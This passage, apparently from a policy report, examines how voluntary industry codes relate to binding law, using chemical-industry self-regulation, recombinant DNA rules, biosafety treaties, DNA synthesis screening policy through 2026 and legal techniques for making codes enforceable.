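The model has three stages. First, firms choose a voluntary cut in pollution, V, which they cannot later reverse. Citizens, who buy the firms' products but dislike the pollution, then decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign costs them a fixed amount f to inform themselves and organise, plus m for lobbying, while firms spend l on lobbying against them. The total cut, T(V), is the voluntary cut plus whatever the law adds. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

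If U(x) is what a cut of size x is worth to citizens, after any rise in prices, they will not campaign as long as

U(V) ≥ U(T(V)) − m(V) − f

Firms look for the smallest V that meets this condition. They volunteer it if π(V), their profit with that cut and no campaign, is higher than π(T(0)) − l(0), their profit after a campaign.

T and m depend on V, the voluntary cut, because V changes how hard each side lobbies. Citizens who already have part of what they want lobby less, and firms that have already made the cheap cuts resist the expensive ones harder. The law therefore adds less than it would have without the voluntary cut, but in the model's main case the total cut still rises.

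Here is an example with invented numbers. Each tonne of pollution avoided is worth $1 million to citizens and costs firms $200,000. If firms volunteer nothing, citizens campaign for and win a law that cuts 60 tonnes. Citizens spend $16 million on organising and $14 million on lobbying, for a net gain of $30 million. Firms spend $12 million on the cuts and $5 million on lobbying, for a total of $17 million.

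Suppose the firms volunteer 30 tonnes, which gives citizens the same $30 million as the law without a campaign. Citizens would still campaign if that brought the total to 66 tonnes for $10 million of lobbying and $16 million of organising, because they would end up with $40 million. If the firms volunteer 45 tonnes instead, a campaign would bring the total to 69 tonnes for $8 million of lobbying and the same $16 million of organising. That would leave citizens with the $45 million they already have, so they don't campaign. The firms pay $9 million instead of $17 million, and citizens are $15 million better off than with the law.

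How much firms volunteer depends heavily on the cost of organising. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Cost of organising | Firms volunteer | Citizens' gain from the voluntary cut | Citizens' gain from a campaign if firms volunteer nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 69 tonnes | $69 million | $46 million |
| $16 million | 45 tonnes | $45 million | $30 million |
| $40 million | 9 tonnes | $9 million | $6 million |
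| $46 million or more | Nothing | $0 | None, so citizens don't campaign |

Citizens do better with the voluntary cut in every row except the last, where they get nothing either way. Maxwell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever firms choose to forestall a law, as long as lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Without that condition, a voluntary cut could weaken the citizens' threat so much that they would have done better to lobby for a law from the start.

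The code is compared with a law that citizens must pay to win, which is a low standard. The model also implies that campaigns produce weaker laws than society would want, because each citizen is tempted to leave the work to others. In the third row, firms cut 9 tonnes under the code when a law would have cut 60. The code counts as an improvement only because a campaign would have used up nearly all of the citizens' gain from the law. People downwind who take no part in the campaign would much prefer the law.

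In this model, making it cheaper for citizens to campaign can leave them worse off. Suppose lobbying costs the firms $1 million instead of $5 million, so a law costs them $13 million in total. If organising costs citizens $4 million, the firms volunteer 63 tonnes for $12.6 million. If a government grant pays for the organising, the firms would have to volunteer 69 tonnes for $13.8 million, so they risk a law instead. Citizens then end up with $46 million instead of $63 million. Maxwell and colleagues therefore doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer advocates.

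Firms have a free-rider problem too, because each would like its competitors to make the cuts. A trade association can coordinate them and so forestall laws that firms acting separately could not, and Maxwell and colleagues want antitrust authorities to allow this. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds boycotts and time to the analysis. It finds that self-regulation saves the cost of administering a law but causes delays.

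### The test on toxic releases

Maxwell and colleagues tested the main prediction, that a greater threat of law makes firms volunteer more, on 17 toxic chemicals that no regulation then limited. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40 per cent across the United States between 1987 and 1992. For each state and year, the researchers divided releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of the pollution. They measured the threat mainly by membership per head in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council.

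States with more members had lower releases, even after the analysis accounted for income, population, land and water area, and the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. States that began with dirtier industries also cut their releases more, and over the six years every state except Montana moved closer to the others.

This fits the model, but Sierra Club membership reflects more than the threat of a law. States with many members probably also have more lawsuits, more local news about pollution and stricter enforcement of existing rules. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also running a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals while releases were falling. From 1991 to 1994 releases of these chemicals fell by 42 per cent, against 22 per cent for the other chemicals companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that firms took the programme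 as a hint of regulation to come.

### Did members pollute less?

The model assumes that citizens can see the voluntary cut and that firms can't go back on it. Responsible Care met neither condition, because nobody outside a company could see how well it was carrying out the practices.

King and Lenox tested what difference membership made, using data on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

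The chemical firms that joined Responsible Care were bigger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than was typical for their line of business. After 1990 they improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler calculations, but the gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members' reductions sped up after 1990, while members' continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned the attention of campaigners and officials towards companies that had not joined. If so, some of the non-members' improvement was due to the code, and comparing them with members makes the code look less effective than it was.

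Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that the study could not settle the matter. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so a calculation that depends on those changes rests on few cases. Some of the output data were also poor, since a plant whose production fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Firms choose whether to join the code, which can distort estimates of its effect. If dirtier firms join because they need help, the code will look less effective than it is, and if firms that were about to clean up anyway join, it will look more effective. The study therefore used facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would be a member. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but shouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

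A study published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that plants owned by members of the industry code released 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap was equal to roughly four years of that decline. An earlier draft with a smaller sample found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some calculations. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found that members cut pollution more than other firms.

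It is less clear why a code would make pollution worse. King and Lenox had suggested that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes firms look alike and gives outsiders less reason to single out the bad ones. That would explain the result, but nobody has shown directly that members relaxed their efforts for this reason.

The code did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents at chemical plants that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found that membership reduced them by about two thirds. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which destroys equipment and makes the news, while routine releases into the air cost it much less.

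### Why outside audits changed little

King and Lenox concluded that a code needs penalties, applied by outsiders who know what firms are doing. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to inspect one another. That institute has twice shown its findings to the government regulator, which then ordered one plant to shut down. An earlier Australian study, Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), found similar weaknesses in Responsible Care and proposed giving government and the public a role alongside industry.

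The American association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, adopted independent certification in 2002 and made it mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

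The likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company's management system includes procedures for tasks such as unloading a tanker, which may reveal little about how much the plant releases. They also visit only the headquarters and some of the plants, according to *Responsible Care*, a page by SRI Quality System Registrar, one of the approved certifiers. Because the standard never set a level of pollution, an outside check probably adds little to it.

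Codes seem to work better when a customer or supplier enforces them. Nash describes how chemical makers, to satisfy Responsible Care, began inspecting the distributors who carried their products. Some stopped using distributors that fell short, so a distributor risked losing business as well as its reputation. The distributors' trade association then wrote a stricter code, with compulsory outside verification, and ended the membership of nine companies that refused it.

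### Whether people settle for a code

Even a weak code can forestall a law if people believe in it. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured the effect on their support for government rules. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

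The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported an effect only when nearly all companies took part. Neither result fits Responsible Care well, because its members accounted for most of the American industry's output but only about a tenth of its firms.

Malhotra thinks the tactic extends well beyond pollution. In a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, he gives the example of stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices plunge and may prevent a tax.

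The experiments measured opinions, and opinions alone do not move a legislature. But the experiments do address a weak assumption in the economic model, that citizens know what a voluntary cut is worth to them. People in the experiments had little to go on except the companies' promise. If people would accept a modest promise in real life, companies could hold off a law by promising less than the model predicts, and never have to keep the promise. Dana and Nadler (2019) note in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that displacing a law this way can bring benefits only if the companies' effort is genuine.

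### The laws that Bhopal produced

Responsible Care did not stop the laws that followed Bhopal, and in the United States it came too late to stop the first of them. The chemical industry had first responded with a voluntary programme, begun in 1985, under which plants would tell their neighbours about hazards and plan for emergencies with local officials. That August a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital and showed Americans that accidents like Bhopal did not happen only in poor countries.

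In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required local committees to plan for chemical accidents, and companies to tell those committees what chemicals they stored and to report dangerous leaks at once. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory, which supplied the data for the studies of Responsible Care. Factories with ten or more employees had to file a public report each year on their releases of any listed chemical if they made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it or used more than 10,000.

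The act set no limit on pollution, but it let investors and campaigners compare companies. When the EPA first published the figures in June 1989, the companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Those with the largest losses later cut their releases more than others in their industry. In the terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, the act lowered f, the cost of getting informed and organised. A binding disclosure rule therefore probably contributed to much of the voluntary pollution cuts after 1987.

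A year after members ratified Responsible Care, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. The amendments required the EPA to set technology standards for 189 hazardous air pollutants and to make plants prepare for accidental releases. They also created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency added its own binding rules on dangerous processes, after an explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas killed 23 people. Responsible Care may have made these rules milder, but it didn't prevent them.

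### Plant security from code to law and back

The code was more useful to the industry after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant or steal ingredients for a bomb. No federal law covered security at most plants. In 2002 the American Chemistry Council added a security code to Responsible Care. Members had to assess and fix each site's weak points and have outsiders confirm the work.

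That July a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill by Senator Jon Corzine to make such assessments compulsory. The bill would also have pushed plants towards safer chemicals and processes, a provision the industry strongly opposed. Companies could point to the new code as evidence that they were already acting, and the bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. Lobbying probably did more than the code to stop the bill, but the two reinforced each other.

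The code covered too few sites. Council members owned a small minority of the roughly 15,000 sites that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and a terrorist could attack any of them. Members were paying for fences, cameras and guards while some competitors spent nothing on security. By 2005 the council was asking Congress for a federal law.

Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the power to regulate security at chemical sites in October 2006, and the department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in April 2007. A site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it. The department sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers, and each site needed a security plan that met 18 standards, including ones for controlling access and screening staff. The department could inspect a site, fine a company or order a site to close.

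The industry got much of what it wanted in the details. The department could not reject a plan for lacking a particular security measure, so it couldn't require anyone to switch to a safer chemical. The department was also slow, and did not approve its first plan until 2012. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines the standards as one precedent for rules on AI companies.

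Congress had also given the 2006 law an expiry date, which it kept extending. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for another extension. With days left, the Senate could pass it in time only through a procedure that needs every senator's agreement, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The authority lapsed on 28 July 2023. About 3,200 high-risk sites no longer had to follow their security plans, inspectors lost the right to enter, and the government stopped checking people with access to the sites against its terrorist watchlist.

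This softening was accidental. Hardly anyone had argued that voluntary measures would be better, and the American Chemistry Council wanted the rules back. Two years after the lapse, Congress had still not restored them. The federal cybersecurity agency that ran the programme offers free advice and site assessments to companies that ask, through a voluntary scheme called ChemLock. Council members must still follow the 2002 security code to keep their membership. Some plants remain under other binding rules, such as the Coast Guard's for sites at ports and the EPA's on accidental releases, but for most of the others security is again up to the company.

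## From scientists' guidelines to law in genetic engineering

Molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s, before the work had hurt anyone, whereas chemical companies wrote Responsible Care after an accident had killed thousands of people. The US government then made the biologists' rules a condition of its research grants. In 1977 nearly everyone involved expected Congress to pass a law extending the rules to all laboratories, but it never did. Europe began with similar guidelines and turned them into law in 1990.

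### A pause without a law

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides and may also make the proteins they encode.

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Researchers seem to have respected the request, although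 no law backed it.

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier ones, and to keep avoiding the most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* reported two years later that they also pressed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set safety levels for different experiments. One precaution, "biological containment", was to use strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a test tube.

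The scientists agreed partly because they feared regulation. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke writes that a large motive for the conference was to avoid rules written by outsiders, and that the field was still small enough for a voluntary consensus. Some famous scientists, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, still voted against the recommendations.

Asilomar's attempt to forestall legislation went badly at first. Newspapers that had ignored the subject began printing alarming stories about it, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months after the conference. He complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a legal history. A bill he sponsored in 1975 to set up a study commission failed.

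### Rules attached to grants

NIH published its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks and showers. For each kind of experiment, they specified the level required and how weakened the bacterium had to be. They also prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of an altered organism into the environment. Maxine Singer, an organiser of Asilomar, told California legislators that scientists were taking these precautions although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism (Singer 1977, *Testimony/California State Legislature*).

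NIH had no general power to regulate science, but it could attach conditions to its grants. A university that wanted a grant had to set up a committee to review recombinant DNA projects, and a researcher who broke the rules could lose funding. From the end of 1978, any institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the rules to all such research, including projects NIH did not fund.

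In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew part of his funding as a penalty. The guidelines bound only people who took federal money, so NIH could not have penalized a company scientist for doing the same. Companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and that year NIH started a scheme that let them submit projects for review while keeping their trade secrets. Nobody outside the companies could check whether they submitted everything.

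The same text was therefore binding at a university but voluntary at a nearby firm. A funding condition can create an obligation quickly, without a vote in Congress, but one of its main limits is that it binds only people who need the money.

### Cambridge makes its own rules

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed the first American law on recombinant DNA. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory there at the second-highest containment level. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something might crawl out of it, "such as a Frankenstein", and the city council asked for a halt. According to Time, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to a moratorium on work at that level while an eight-member citizens' board studied it. The board included a nurse, a structural engineer and a businessman who sold heating oil.

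After months of testimony, the board concluded that the research could go ahead with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, but it applied to everyone in the city, including companies. When biotechnology firms wanted to open there in 1981, the council wrote a new ordinance that required them to get a permit and follow the NIH guidelines. Cambridge has since become one of the world's largest centres of the industry, so the ordinances at least didn't drive it away.

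Scientists worried less about the Cambridge rules than about hundreds of towns each writing their own, and several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland did pass laws. This worry made some universities want a federal statute, provided it preempted, or overrode, state and local rules.

### Why Congress did not pass a law

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, was the first witness when the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment held a hearing on three of them on 17 March 1977 (*Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977). Every version would have used the NIH guidelines as its safety standards, and hardly anybody disputed those. People disagreed about who would enforce them and whether a city could go further. Kennedy wanted an independent commission with power to license laboratories, and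 his bill let states and towns set stricter rules. Paul Rogers, who chaired the subcommittee, preferred to leave enforcement to the health department.

Scientists came to see the hazards as smaller while Congress was considering the bills. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, who had developed weakened strains of *E. coli* for NIH, circulated a long letter arguing that the usual laboratory strain could not become dangerous by accident. That June a meeting of infectious disease specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached much the same conclusion. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that Congress was moving towards a law just when some of the people who had first raised the alarm were no longer worried.

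Those scientists then lobbied against the bills. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason that sided with them, reports that a letter opposing Kennedy's bill gathered 137 signatures at a scientific conference in June. Harvard's lobbyists focused on the House bill. They had backed Rogers's first version for its strong language on federal standards, but withdrew support when an amendment weakened it. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the committee chairman, Harley Staggers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff said the draft had procedural errors, and Rogers wrote another version.

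Kennedy dropped his bill in September 1977, and the full House never voted on its bill in 1978. In December 1978 NIH relaxed its guidelines, lowering the containment level for many experiments and exempting others. It also added more members of the public to its advisory committee, which partly answered Kennedy's complaint that decisions were made in private. By then a statute would have enforced much weaker rules than Congress had intended, and few members still thought one was worth passing.

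New evidence, the usual explanation for the bills' failure, can only be part of the reason, because the most direct test of the risk came after Congress had backed away. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and published the reassuring results in 1979. Congress had relied on expert opinion, which was more persuasive because some of the experts had themselves asked for the restrictions. The split over preemption also mattered, since universities that might have supported a law with a strong federal override had no reason to support one without it. There was also no accident comparable to Bhopal to keep the public interested.

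The experts turned out to be right about the hazard. Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to recombinant DNA research of this kind. That supports the case against legislating in 1977, but it makes the record a poor test of voluntary rules. If the experiments were never very dangerous, weak and strong rules would have produced the same result.

### The 1986 framework

Federal policymakers returned to the subject when scientists wanted to test altered organisms outside the laboratory. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria that researchers at Berkeley had altered to protect plants from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. NIH had no authority over a company that wanted to run the same test with its own money.

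The Reagan administration settled the matter in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws. Agencies would regulate a product based on its characteristics and intended use, not on whether it was genetically engineered. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee engineered drugs and food, the Environmental Protection Agency would oversee engineered pesticides and new chemicals, and the Department of Agriculture would use its powers over plant pests. Companies liked this because it gave them a route to government approval without a new law that might have singled them out.

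In the United States, NIH kept relaxing its guidelines for laboratory work, while anyone selling an engineered product had to satisfy binding laws, many of them written before the technology existed.

Old statutes fit new products unevenly. The Department of Agriculture could regulate most engineered crops only because developers had made them with genes from a plant pest or a bacterium that infects plants. In 2011 it decided that it had no authority over a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass because the developer had shot the genes into the plant on metal particles and used no plant pest, even though the method was irrelevant to worries about the grass spreading.

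### Europe writes a law for the method

Europe's early history looks much like America's. Britain set up an advisory group in 1976, but from 1978 it also required both companies and universities to notify the authorities of genetic engineering work. In 1978 the European Commission proposed a directive, a type of law that member states must carry out through their own legislation. It would have required researchers to get authorisation in advance. As scientists' fears faded, the Commission withdrew the proposal, and in 1982 the member states adopted a non-binding recommendation instead.

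Directives came eight years later, when commercial products were nearly ready. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986, and Green parties in Germany and elsewhere were campaigning for strict rules or a ban. The Commission was trying to create a single European market by 1992 and didn't want each of the twelve member countries to set its own rules. Its environment department did much of the drafting, whereas in the United States the agencies in charge had long experience approving drugs, food and pesticides.

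A German court gave industry a reason to want a law too. The chemical company Hoechst had built a plant in Frankfurt to make human insulin with engineered bacteria. In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse held that nobody could operate such a plant until parliament had passed a law on genetic engineering. Voluntary guidelines alone could not give Hoechst permission that would hold up in court. Germany passed its Gene Technology Act the following year.

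The European Community adopted two directives in April 1990. One covered work in laboratories and factories. The other required anyone who wanted to release an engineered organism, or sell a product containing one, to submit an assessment of the risks and get a government's consent. Once one country had approved a product, the others had to admit it, unless they objected and the dispute went to a vote. An engineered maize plant needed this consent even if it had the same trait as a conventionally bred plant, which needed none.

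The resulting regime was much stricter but did not run more smoothly. Several governments refused to approve new engineered crops from 1998, and the Community authorised none until 2004. The directives did not require this halt, but they gave each government a vote, and after the scare over mad cow disease many citizens didn't trust official assurances about food. Governments could use the binding procedure to delay decisions, as they have with the listing of chemicals under the Rotterdam Convention.

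### From guidelines to the Cartagena Protocol

Developing countries feared that companies would use their territory to test organisms that were hard to test at home. In 1986, for example, an American institute had tested an engineered rabies vaccine on cattle in Argentina without the government's permission. At the 1992 Earth Summit, these countries won a clause in the Convention on Biological Diversity requiring its members to consider a protocol, or further treaty under the convention, on biosafety.

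The United States and some other producers of the technology preferred guidelines. Britain and the Netherlands drafted a set, and governments adopted the final text in Cairo in December 1995 as UNEP's International Technical Guidelines for Safety in Biotechnology. The guidelines explained how to assess risks, train officials and share information. The pesticide rules grew from a code into a treaty, but these guidelines neither led to the biotechnology treaty nor delayed it. The convention's members had already decided in November 1995 to negotiate a protocol, and they treated the guidelines as a stopgap for countries that had no rules yet.

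In the negotiations, the Miami Group of large crop exporters, which included Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States, did not want to have to seek consent for every cargo of grain. Most developing countries wanted consent to be required for everything, and the European Union wanted governments to be able to refuse imports when the science was uncertain. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999, but the parties reached agreement in Montreal in January 2000.

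The compromise depends on what the buyer will do with the crop. If a company wants to ship engineered maize seed for planting, the importing government must receive a description and a risk assessment before the first shipment. It has 270 days to decide and may refuse because of scientific uncertainty. The protocol doesn't require this consent if the maize is for animal feed, though the importing government can still apply its own laws. The shipping papers must say that the cargo "may contain" engineered organisms. This spared exporters from separating engineered grain from ordinary grain in every silo and ship.

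The Cartagena Protocol took effect in 2003 and has more than 170 parties. Only members of the Convention on Biological Diversity can join, which excludes the United States. President Clinton signed the convention in 1993, but the Senate has never voted on it. Senate opponents objected mainly to its terms on land use, patents and the sharing of technology. The United States' position in the protocol talks gives little reason to think it would have ratified the agreement even as a member of the convention. American exporters still have to follow the import rules of the countries they sell to.

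After the Cartagena Protocol was adopted in 2000, the United Nations helped more than 100 countries draft national biosafety rules, which is probably the protocol's clearest effect. It did less to settle the dispute between the United States and the European Union that Shaffer and Pollack describe. When the United States brought a World Trade Organization case against the EU's halt in approving genetically modified products, the EU cited the protocol. In 2006 the WTO panel declined to apply it because not all WTO members had joined it.

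### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers can now have DNA made for them instead of cutting it out of an organism. They can send a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them, or buy a benchtop machine and make it in the laboratory. Most orders are harmless, but someone could try to buy genetic material from a dangerous pathogen, so responsible companies compare orders with lists of worrying sequences and check who the customer is.

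The industry began the voluntary stage in 2009, when the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of large suppliers, adopted a common screening protocol and a rival trade group adopted its own. Loke notes that four companies then controlled about 80 per cent of the market, and that pharmaceutical companies with a lot of purchasing power had pressed suppliers to screen. That November the US Department of Health and Human Services published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and it issued the final version in 2010. Loke finds it strange that the government's text was weaker than either industry standard. One possible reason is that the department was writing for the whole industry, including small firms that had joined neither group.

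HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) covered more products and also advised customers, but it was still voluntary. The obligation came through funding, as it had in 1976. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told officials to write a screening rule, partly out of concern that AI could help people design pathogens. In April 2024 the White House science office released a framework that made federal life-sciences funding conditional on buying DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that attested to their own screening, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

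Gene synthesis screening moved from voluntary standards to requirements less steadily than AEI's opinion article *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* suggests. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, funded researchers were to start checking their suppliers on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. They took 18 months. In 2026, an analyst for the California Legislature could not tell whether the 2024 framework still applied, and noted that Pennsylvania State University's website described it as paused. As with the security rules for chemical plants, the screening rules weakened for a while although hardly anyone had argued that they should.

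The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy's main improvement, which is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools. Suppliers must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved tool hasn't cleared. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

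In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would go further. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would replace the voluntary federal guidelines with Commerce Department regulations. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 industry protocol | Members of the consortium | The companies themselves | None in law |
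| 2010 and 2023 federal guidance | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| 2024 framework | Researchers with federal life-science funding | Suppliers vouch for themselves | Possible loss of funding |
| November 2026 policy | The same researchers, who may buy only from approved suppliers | NIST tests tools and suppliers | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion, liability under the law on defrauding the government |
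| Senate bill | Every company selling DNA or synthesis machines to US customers | Audits and surprise tests | Damages of up to $750,000 for a company |

A researcher's violation of the 2026 policy can also count against the whole university, which gives administrators a strong reason to police their own staff. This provision closely resembles the condition NIH adopted in 1978. The old gap also remains, because a privately funded laboratory may buy from a supplier that screens nothing, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

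Biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the policy but have also listed its gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work on time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that some key terms were still vague and hoped that suppliers would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy them back.

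Several of the companies that would have to obey the Senate bill support it. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's backers. Both already pay for screening and compete with suppliers that don't, as chemical makers did with plant security. A June 2026 open letter also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. According to Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who would bear none of the cost. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, considers this mix of industry support and bipartisan concern for national security unusual, but warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules.

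Congress has so far moved furthest on the least demanding version. On 20 July 2026 the House passed a bill that would have NIST develop standards and best practices and would authorise $5 million a year for the work. Its floor manager told members that it "does not create a new regulatory regime", according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). A House bill with binding rules, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) records. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for the next Congress. The standards bill could prepare the way for regulation, because a regulator needs reliable tests, but it could also let members say they have dealt with the problem.

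California bills have relied on standards written by others. An earlier bill would have accepted membership of the industry consortium, or an equally strong protocol, as proof of compliance. A 2026 bill, AB 1864, would make suppliers follow the 2024 federal framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to the California Senate Health Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). The version before the committee in June specified the framework as revised in September 2024. The federal government has since replaced that document, so a law with that wording would hold suppliers to an abandoned standard.

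Britain published its own voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission instead proposed a law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would require companies that sell certain synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the European Union to screen orders and customers, whoever pays for the research. The Act cannot bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Since DNA is easy to post across borders, Hopkins argues that making screening a condition of access to a large market may spread it faster than diplomacy would. The Senate bill would work this way too, because it covers foreign companies that sell to American customers.

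## How licences and statutes turn voluntary codes into obligations

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health took much of its approach to genetic engineering from the scientists at Asilomar, and grant recipients who didn't comply could lose their funding. Regulators often adopt existing codes like this, because technical standards take years to write and specialists may already have written a good one. Funding conditions apply only to people who want the money, but lawyers have at least five other ways to give a voluntary code legal effect.

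| Technique | What triggers it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | A company needs a regulator's permission to operate | A fine or the loss of the licence |
| Reference in a statute or regulation | Lawmakers name the code in the law | The same penalties as for breaking the law itself |
| Proof of compliance | A law sets a general duty, and regulators accept the code as one way to meet it | No direct penalty, but the company has to show that it met the duty some other way |
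| Negligence | Somebody suffers harm and sues | Damages, if the court finds the company careless |
| Deception law | A company tells the public that it keeps a promise or follows a code, and doesn't | In the United States, usually an order first, then fines for breaking the order |

### How the techniques work

Licence conditions are the easiest of the five to enforce, because the regulator already knows who the company is and the company will probably want more licences. American satellites need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) because they use radio. In 2012 the broadcaster DISH told the FCC that it would retire its EchoStar-7 satellite to an orbit 300 km above its working one. The satellite ran short of fuel in 2022 and rose only about 120 km. DISH admitted liability in 2023 and paid $150,000, the FCC's first penalty over space debris. That is a trivial sum for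 a satellite operator, so the threat to future licences probably matters more.

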